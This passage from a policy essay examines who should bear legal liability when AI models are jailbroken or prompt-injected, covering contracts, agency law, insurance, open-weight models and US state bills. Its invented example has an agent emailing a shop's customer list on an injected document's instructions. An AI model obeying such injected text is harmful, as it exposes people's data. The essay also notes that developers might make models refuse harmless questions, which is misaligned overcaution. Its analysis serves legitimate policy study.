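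A careful shop would therefore attack its own agent before launch, but the same suppliers restrict such attacks. Anthropic forbids jailbreaking and prompt injection without its prior authorisation. OpenAI forbids customers from bypassing its safety mitigations or letting their users do so, and AWS forbids intentionally bypassing safety filters. A shop that tests only its own filter and the agent's permissions probably breaks none of these rules, but the most informative test is an attack on the whole system, including the developer's guardrail. Suppliers that expect their customers to test should say plainly that customers may attack their own deployments in good faith.

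Deployers can ask better questions about a guardrail even if they aren't allowed to attack it. Burt and colleagues suggest asking which risks it does not cover, how consistent it is, what evidence there is that it works and what happens when it fails. The last question would have helped the furniture shop most, because the answer was that its agent could email the whole customer list to anyone.

### Customers who never signed

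A contract generally binds only the parties to it, so the caps do not limit what the 3,000 customers can claim from Anthropic or the filter supplier. The customers may have accepted the shop's terms, but those terms cannot take away some rights. California, for example, lets consumers claim at least about $100 each if thieves take certain unencrypted personal data because a business lacked reasonable security. For 3,000 customers, that comes to the $300,000 in the example.

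The shop's customers, if they sued Anthropic, would face the same difficulties over duty and financial loss as any other outsider. If they won, Anthropic could try to recover the money from the shop under the indemnity. The contracts affect who ultimately pays, but they don't reduce what the victims can claim. An indemnity is worth nothing if the shop is bankrupt, which gives a developer some reason to care how small deployers use its model.

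Courts may also find other grounds for holding a supplier liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that Workday acted as the agent of the employers who used its software. The ruling was preliminary and did not involve an attack, but it suggests that a supplier may sometimes have to answer claims from people who are not its customers.

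Victims who know whom to blame may still get no response. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm. When a major technology company had both developed and deployed the system, many cases drew little or no formal response. The researchers also found tentative evidence that harmed organisations got more substantial responses than individual users did. The database is not a representative sample, but the pattern is plausible, since a business customer often has a contract and an account manager.

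### Whose agent is it?

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of the person or organisation that deploys it. He notes that a company is liable for what its human writers publish and bound by contracts its human agents sign. If it could avoid these obligations by blaming faulty AI, it would have a reason to replace people with machines. Schneier starts from the German ruling on Google's AI Overviews and also cites Air Canada, which argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The law firm Jones Walker points out that the Air Canada decision does not bind American courts and came from a simple consumer dispute.

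The rule fits the furniture shop fairly well. If a clerk handed the customer list to a plausible impostor, the shop would still be responsible for poor security, and it should make little difference that the impostor fooled a machine instead. Schneier also asks who will pay when a personal shopping agent buys something its owner does not want. OpenAI has since answered this for its own Dots agents with terms that make users responsible for transactions made on their behalf and require them to monitor their accounts.

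The main objection is that deployers cannot inspect the model they rent. This matters in agency law because an agency relationship depends on the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, having the right to control the agent (standard definition, quoted in Desai 2026, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*). The shop writes the agent's instructions, but it cannot read the model's weights or adjust Anthropic's classifiers. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, adds that neither developers nor deployers can fully anticipate what such systems will do. *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* asks whether an AI system acts for its user or for the company that made it. The shop's agent acts partly for both, since the developer's guardrails can make it refuse the shop's orders.

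Employers cannot read their employees' minds either, yet they are responsible for much of what employees do at work. The shop had a good deal of control over the agent because it chose the agent's tasks and what it could access. The objection is stronger when the model changes. Under its 2025 contract, OpenAI may update its services and has to notify customers only if an update materially reduces what the services can do, so an update might make a model easier to hijack without the shop hearing about it. The shop can request independent audit reports on OpenAI's security controls once a year, but the contract does not guarantee that those audits cover resistance to prompt injection.

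Still, the shop could compensate its customers and then recover a fair share from the developer if the developer's weak guardrail contributed to the loss. Schneier's rule allows this, but the 12-month cap prevents it. Deployers who feel they are paying for a model they cannot inspect therefore have more reason to object to the caps than to the rule.

### Models that anyone can download

If the shop had built its agent on a model with published weights, more parties might be involved, each with different powers.

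| Party | What it can still control | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, refusal training, the licence and whether to publish | Repair or recall copies that others hold |
| Host, such as a cloud platform | Filters, monitoring and accounts on its own computers | Monitor copies that run elsewhere |
| Modifier | What further training changes or removes, and who receives the result | Recall its version once it has published it |
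| Deployer | Which copy to use, what it can access and which filters to add | Rely on the original developer's tests of a modified copy |

A model's host has much of the control over it that Anthropic has over Claude, but the host need not accept much responsibility. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* passes on each developer's terms. Alibaba's Qwen3 models come under an open-source licence, in which the developer gives no warranty and excludes liability as far as the law allows. AWS may run automated abuse detection on the models it hosts, but it gives no warranty for third-party content. Customers who buy Claude through Bedrock are still subject to Anthropic's liability cap, because Anthropic is the seller and its commercial terms apply.

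*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a proposal on an online forum, would make whoever runs a model responsible for its actions. Google would be responsible for the Chinese model Kimi if it ran Kimi on its own hardware, and a private person would be responsible for a copy of DeepSeek run at home. This puts responsibility on the party best able to monitor the model. It works badly when that party cannot pay damages, and on its own it would not cover someone who removed a model's guardrails and published the modified model without running it. That person knowingly created the danger, so a sensible rule would hold them responsible too. The European directive may do so if they supply the modified model commercially.

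### Who insures the rest?

The shop's remaining hope is insurance. General liability policies mostly cover injuries and damage to physical property, so a claim for stolen records normally falls under a cyber policy. These policies typically pay for investigators, notices and customers' claims after unauthorised access to a computer system. An insurer might argue that the access was authorised, because the shop had allowed the agent to read the records and send emails. The shop would reply that it had never authorised the criminal. The result would depend on the policy's wording, which may predate prompt injection.

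An insurer that pays for the shop's loss can usually take over the shop's claims against its suppliers, but it gets no better rights than the shop had. If it paid $700,000, it could recover at most $60,000 from Anthropic. Insurers therefore have a strong reason to check the shop's precautions or avoid the risk.

Some insurers have chosen to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to claims based on any use of AI.

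Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims that arise when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such policies are better suited to a model that deteriorates than to one that is attacked. If a filter stopped 95% of injections when the insurer assessed it and still stops 95%, a successful attack may be one of the other 5%, and the insurer could argue that the filter performed as expected.

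The AI Underwriting Company connects insurance to testing more directly. Its AIUC-1 standard for AI agents requires outsiders to run regular adversarial tests, and certification helps a company qualify for cover. The AI Underwriting Company profits from selling both the standard and the insurance, which gives it a reason to certify customers, but the insurers behind the policies lose money if certified agents keep failing. The company's description of the scheme is evidence that some insurers want guardrails tested, but it does not show that certified agents suffer fewer successful attacks.

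Showing that would require claims data, which are scarce for such a new risk. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries, describes how quickly the exposure can grow. OpenClaw, a free agent that can read email and run commands on its user's computer, collected 80,000 stars on the software site GitHub within days in January 2026 and had over 260,000 by March.

Companies' public filings do not fill the gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved. The companies had named the relevant type of risk in their filings for 67% of system failures, a category that includes attacks, but had reported fewer than 2% of all the incidents. Meta's January 2026 annual report, for example, mentions prompt injection only as something that could happen. An insurer can learn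 from such a filing that a company worries about injection, but not how often injections succeed or what they cost.

There is better evidence that insurers check precautions after a loss. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a customer's cyber policy after a ransomware attack. The customer had said it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but Travelers said it protected only the firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The furniture shop could face the same problem if it had told its insurer that a filter checked every message, but the criminal's document arrived by a route the filter didn't cover.

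## Who should bear responsibility?

Under present rules, a patient hurt in a hospital cyberattack, or a shop whose agent leaks its customer list, may have to bear a loss that someone else could have prevented. People who want to change this disagree about whether the attacker, the developer, the deployer or the public should pay, partly because they disagree about what the payment is for. Only a party with money can compensate a victim, but preventing the next attack means putting pressure on a party that could have stopped this one, and that may be someone else.

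### The attacker

The simplest view is that the attacker alone should be responsible, because only the attacker wanted the harm. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, proposes new offences for knowingly bypassing an AI system's guardrails. Krook worries that when AI agents hire people online to run errands, a crime could happen without any participant understanding it. The agent cannot have criminal intent, and the courier it hired may not know about the crime. Under the proposed offences, prosecutors could at least charge anyone who had deliberately bypassed the agent's guardrails.

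Such an offence would let the police step in before a jailbreak led to an attack. It would add little after somebody had shut down a hospital's computers, because hacking is already a crime. It also wouldn't cover the patient's bills, and attackers are often anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

An offence of "knowingly bypassing a guardrail" would also cover the daily work of FAR.AI and UK AISI. Supporters could narrow it to people who intend to cause harm or help with a crime, which would protect most honest testers in theory. Security researchers have faced the same problem for decades, because the main US anti-hacking statute, from 1986, has no exception for research. The Justice Department waited until May 2022 to tell prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, and a later administration could withdraw that policy. Legislators who want a jailbreaking offence should therefore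 write an exception for good-faith research into the law itself.

### The developer, if it was careless

Supporters of a negligence rule think a company should pay for its own mistakes, not for crimes that it took reasonable care to prevent. In principle, the rule makes the developer take every precaution worth its cost and leaves it free to offer a useful product. Anthropic made a related point in a comment that NTIA quoted in 2024, warning that holding developers "solely responsible for all potential harms could hinder progress in AI".

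It is hard to establish what reasonable care required. The victim has to reconstruct a guardrail she never saw, and several companies may have run parts of it. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that without a method for dividing fault among them, either victims go uncompensated or developers face losses they cannot predict. Agreed standards would help with both problems. If a model failed against attacks that FAR.AI's minimum standard requires it to resist, that would help the victim prove carelessness, and a developer could check before launch whether its model met the standard. But no such standard yet covers adaptive attacks.

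### The developer, careless or not

Even a careful developer leaves some risk. In the earlier invented example, a $3 million classifier cut the chance of a $200 million loss from 4% to 1%. The remaining 1% chance is an expected loss of $2 million, and under a negligence rule the careful developer pays none of it. If the launch would earn $1.5 million in profit, a developer liable only for negligence would go ahead, while a strictly liable one would wait until its guardrail improved. Supporters of strict liability think the second result is right because a company that profits from a risk should pay for the harm it causes others.

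The victim would also not have to argue about reasonable care. A letter from the University of San Diego (2025) supported California's law against blaming an AI system's autonomy. It argued that developers have less reason to be careful if they don't expect to pay for the harm their inventions cause.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, went further in a 2024 paper. He proposed treating the most advanced AI systems like blasting with explosives, for which American courts already impose strict liability. He also wanted courts to add punitive damages when a small accident could easily have been a disaster, since a disaster might leave nobody able to pay. If one in 1,000 accidents of a certain kind would become a $100 billion catastrophe, each small one would carry an extra $100 million in damages. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had money. But a jury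 would have little evidence for estimating the odds of a catastrophe.

The main objection to strict liability is that a developer pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. If the launch would also give users $10 million of value beyond what they pay, delaying it to avoid $2 million of expected harm isn't worthwhile. Developers could recover some of that value through higher prices, though not from people who use a free version.

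Older industries offer some evidence on how much liability discourages new products. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), found that American manufacturers with low or moderate liability costs spent more on research as those costs rose, while very high costs had the opposite effect. This suggests that the size of liability costs matters more than whether the rule is strict. However, their data came from makers of conventional goods, few of whom had customers who deliberately tried to defeat the product's safety features.

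Some politicians want criminal penalties as well. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several US senators from both parties have called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. Krook would add strict-liability offences for developers where the harm is public or the risk systemic. Payments to victims fit the argument for strict liability. But convicting a careful developer because somebody beat its guardrail is much harder to defend, since nobody knows how to build a guardrail that cannot be beaten.

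### The deployer

The software company Salesforce told NTIA that developers often make general tools with low-risk purposes and that the customer decides how to use them. It argued that only the customer knows the risk to the affected person. This argument fits the furniture shop from the earlier example fairly well.

Salesforce sells such tools, so it would benefit if its customers paid. Deployers object that they would be paying for a model they cannot inspect. The reply is that they could recover the developer's share if the law limited the liability caps in their suppliers' contracts. The US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which NTIA quotes, called for similar legislation for software in general, to stop sellers with market power from "fully disclaiming liability by contract".

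A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, would treat a deployer as the developer if it substantially changed the product, or if it caused the harm by deliberately misusing the product against the terms of an express warranty. A company that trained a model to stop refusing requests would probably be liable as a developer, but a shop that used the model unmodified would not, even if it had given its agent far too much access, which is the more common mistake.

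### The public, for the largest losses

None of these rules works well when the loss is more than the company can pay. Suppose a jailbreak has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to an attack that costs $50 billion, and the developer can pay only $5 billion before it goes bankrupt. The expected harm is $50 million, but the developer expects to pay $5 million. It would therefore turn down a $10 million guardrail that removed the risk.

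The largest developers have more to lose than that. In May 2026 Anthropic was reportedly about to raise $30 billion at a $900 billion valuation, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. But a valuation is not cash, and it could collapse after a catastrophe. Smaller companies that modify or host models would run out of money much sooner.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but that catastrophes are "another story". Its author, Cristian Trout, favours making developers' liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents strict, limited and exclusive, and backing it with compulsory insurance. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, the developer's liability would be capped, and nobody else in the supply chain would be liable.

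The model is the way the US insures nuclear power. Under a 1957 law, each nuclear plant must carry private insurance, now about $500 million. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides how to handle any costs beyond that. Because each operator would have to help pay for another's accident, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute that inspects them all.

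A pool of AI developers would be weaker. There are only a handful of them, and one universal jailbreak might work on several of their models in the same week, so the members could all need the money at once. A deliberate attack also may not count as an accident, which makes terrorism insurance a closer comparison. Many insurers stopped covering terrorism after September 2001. Since 2002 the US government has promised to pay a share of insured losses from a certified attack, currently 80%, once insurers have paid a substantial part themselves.

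Critics of a government backstop for catastrophic losses say taxpayers would be subsidising a dangerous business and giving it less reason to be careful. Supporters can reply that the public would pay for much of a catastrophe anyway, with no say over the guardrails beforehand. A government that promised in advance to cover losses could charge the developer a fee, make it pay the first few billion dollars and insist on adversarial testing. It would have to set the fee with almost no data on past losses.

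### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Several groups submitted versions of this idea to NTIA. Global Partners Digital, for example, wanted to place liability on the parties "best positioned to prevent or mitigate harm".

Taken literally, the test always makes the attacker responsible, because the attacker could have avoided the harm at no cost by not attacking. The test becomes useful once it excludes people who won't change their behavior because they might have to pay. The following figures are invented, and those for prompt injection are per shop.

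| Attack | Possible precaution | Cost | Loss it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a consumer chatbot | The developer adds a classifier | $3 million | $6 million |
| | 2,000 hospitals strengthen their defences | $20 million | $6 million |
| Prompt injection of a shop's agent | The shop restricts what the agent can do | $500 | $4,000 |
| | The developer trains the model to resist | $500 | $2,000 |
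| Public-weight model with its guardrails removed | The developer never publishes the weights | $50 million in lost benefits | $10 million |
| | A download site removes the stripped copies | $500,000 | $2 million |

In the consumer jailbreak, the developer should pay. It runs the chatbot itself, with no separate deployer, and it can protect every hospital at once for much less than the hospitals would spend protecting themselves.

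The shop should bear responsibility for the prompt injection, at least at first. Suppose each shop's expected loss is $5,000, and restricting the agent's permissions prevents 80% of it. Better training would cost the developer $5 million, or $500 for each of its 10,000 shops, and prevent 40% of whatever loss remains. If every shop restricts its agent, $1,000 of expected loss remains at each, so the training would save only $400 per shop and isn't worth $500. But if half the shops never restrict their agents, the training saves $2,000 at each of those and $400 at each of the others. That averages $1,200 per shop, so the developer should act too. A rule that puts the whole loss on deployers therefore works only if they know what to do, which many small deployers do not.

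The stripped model is the hardest case. The person who removed the guardrails could have prevented the harm at no cost, and should pay if anyone can find them. Otherwise, the site that hosts the copies is the party within reach that can act at the lowest cost, though it can stop only part of the harm. The original developer could stop all of it by not publishing, but in the example that would cost honest users five times as much as it saved. If those users gained only $5 million from the model, the developer should bear the loss. Much of the argument about responsibility for open models depends on how much honest users gain from them and how much harm withholding them would prevent, and nobody has measured either well.

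*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) summarises the usual American principle, which limits a maker's responsibility for misuse or later modification that it could not reasonably foresee. The principle is little help to a developer who says it should not answer for what others do to its product, because people have already stripped the guardrails from thousands of models, and any developer can foresee that they will do it again.

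Calabresi's test doesn't address whether the victim gets paid. If the party that could have prevented the loss most cheaply is a furniture shop with $20,000 in the bank, its customers may recover very little. Requiring deployers to carry insurance would solve some of this problem. Looking for one party who should always pay seems like a mistake, since a rule that suits the jailbreak would put the loss from the injection on the wrong company.

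### An immunity bill in Illinois

Whichever party the law holds responsible, it could also offer that party a liability safe harbour, which reduces or removes a company's liability if the company meets set conditions, such as passing an audit. In February 2026 Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which would have given developers of the most advanced models a very broad safe harbour.

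The bill covered "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not have been liable if it had published a safety protocol, followed it before release and published a report on the model. It would have lost this protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not through ordinary carelessness.

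The bill protected developers only in the worst cases. If a terrorist jailbroke a chatbot, used its help to build a biological weapon and seriously injured 99 people, the victims could sue the developer for being careless with its guardrail. If the attack seriously injured 100 people, none of them could sue, as long as the developer had the required documents. The hospital patient from the earlier example would have kept her claim, because a person directed that attack and the harm was too small for the bill to apply.

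It did not require an outside audit either. The protocol had to describe "whether and how" the developer used third parties, which left the same gap as California's SB 53. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's code for general-purpose models, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. The text did not require the models to do well in that evaluation. If the developer saw no material difference in risk between a new model and one it had already evaluated, it did not need to publish the protocol or the report.

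OpenAI supported the bill in April. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), a spokesperson said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed the bill and said that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, who studies AI liability at Drexel University, pointed out that liability for highly dangerous activities usually doesn't depend on the company's state of mind, so a test of intention or recklessness held companies to a very low standard.

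There is a reasonable argument for limiting liability for catastrophes, but SB 3444 limited it without providing a fund for victims. The nuclear law limits liability and also makes sure there is money for victims. American law has likewise protected vaccine makers from many lawsuits since the 1980s, while a tax on each dose pays for a fund for injured people.

In May Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI changed the company's stated position, telling the Illinois Senate that it did not support the safe harbour, had been silent about it, and had backed the bill because it would help align state and national rules. This is hard to accept at face value, since the safe harbour was the centre of the bill and, as Transformer reports, the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI". On 22 May the Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's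 *SB3444* (2026). The bill had missed its deadline, which usually means it will not pass.

### Audits without immunity

Illinois passed a different bill, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Large developers will need an outside audit every year, starting in January 2028 (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). This requirement goes beyond California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but the audit only checks whether a company complies with its own safety framework.

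SB 315 does not itself give victims a right to sue, and CNHI reports that late amendments clarified that it creates no civil liability. It also offers no protection from lawsuits in return for a good audit. A victim could still bring an ordinary negligence claim and ask for the audit report as evidence.

California first considered limiting liability for certified AI, then gradually dropped the idea. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes the March 2025 version of SB 813 as giving civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model or application that a state-designated private body had certified. A later version replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. The bill became law in September 2026, and the official summary in CalMatters' *SB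 813* (2026) includes neither the immunity nor the presumption. By January 2028, a state agency must begin selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks, which will report to the agency and the legislature every year.

The version with a rebuttable presumption deserved more attention than it got. Immunity would end the case as soon as the developer produced its certificate, but under a presumption the patient could still show that the verifier never tried an adaptive attack, or that the developer had since ignored a reported bypass. A serious audit would therefore protect the developer much more than a superficial one. Victims would still be worse off than under ordinary negligence, because they would have to find evidence against an audit whose details they may never have seen.

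Fathom, the organisation behind California's bill, promotes the same approach in other states. As the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield describes it, the government sets safety outcomes, licensed experts verify them, and companies opt in for the benefits. Connecticut has authorised a pilot and Virginia has ordered a study. Connecticut has also created a voluntary safe harbour for businesses that use AI. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that an approved business is presumed to comply with consumer-protection and privacy laws, and has at least ten days to fix a problem before the state takes action. These protections help a deployer facing a regulator, but they fall far short of immunity from claims by injured people.

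All these schemes depend on honest verifiers, and India provides unusually good evidence of what happens when companies choose and pay their own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat that had to commission pollution audits. Normally, the factories picked and paid their auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories then polluted less.

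An auditor chosen by an AI developer has much the same incentives as one chosen by a factory to measure its emissions, although a guardrail is harder to measure than a smokestack, and 300 hours of expert attacks are harder to repeat than an emissions reading. These incentives get worse when the auditor's certificate also protects the developer from lawsuits. A state that wants to offer such protection should first take the choice of auditor away from the developer.

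### Would companies stop writing things down?

Liability without a safe harbour may deter developers from recording flaws, because plaintiffs can use a company's internal safety reports as evidence, as Mukherjee and Chang point out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see OpenAI's support for SB 3444 as a sign that developers take this threat seriously, but OpenAI's worry about liability doesn't show that any developer stopped keeping records.

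General Motors provides a clearer example. For years it failed to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags. An investigation the company commissioned in 2014 found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed its lawyers did not want them to. Regulators also published a GM presentation that advised staff to avoid words such as "defect" in their reports. Poor records made it harder for the company to recognise a fault that was killing people.

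Other industries have protected some safety records without removing liability for harm. Since 1976, US pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA. If the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reports it promptly, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty, but victims of a crash can still sue. A 2005 law lets hospitals send analyses of their errors to specialist safety organisations and keeps those analyses out of most lawsuits, but patients' ordinary medical records can still be used as evidence.

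An AI version could protect a developer's discussion of why its classifier missed an attack, but not the logs or the dates when the jailbreak was reported and fixed. A victim needs those facts to prove that the developer knew and did nothing. Companies would try to claim protection for as much as possible, as some hospitals have, and courts would have to decide what qualifies.

An organisation can disclose its errors without facing more lawsuits. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan at the time, so the programme may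 explain only part of the drop.

Developers' best evidence that fear of lawsuits can be wasteful also comes from medicine. American soldiers treated in military hospitals could not sue over careless treatment, but their families could. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this difference to estimate that immunity cut spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The extra tests and treatment that doctors ordered for fear of being sued apparently did little good, and a developer afraid of lawsuits might likewise block thousands of harmless questions while adding very little safety. The comparison is limited because a doctor without liability still sees the patient and answers to a hospital and a licensing board, while a developer may never learn whom its jailbroken chatbot helped to injure.
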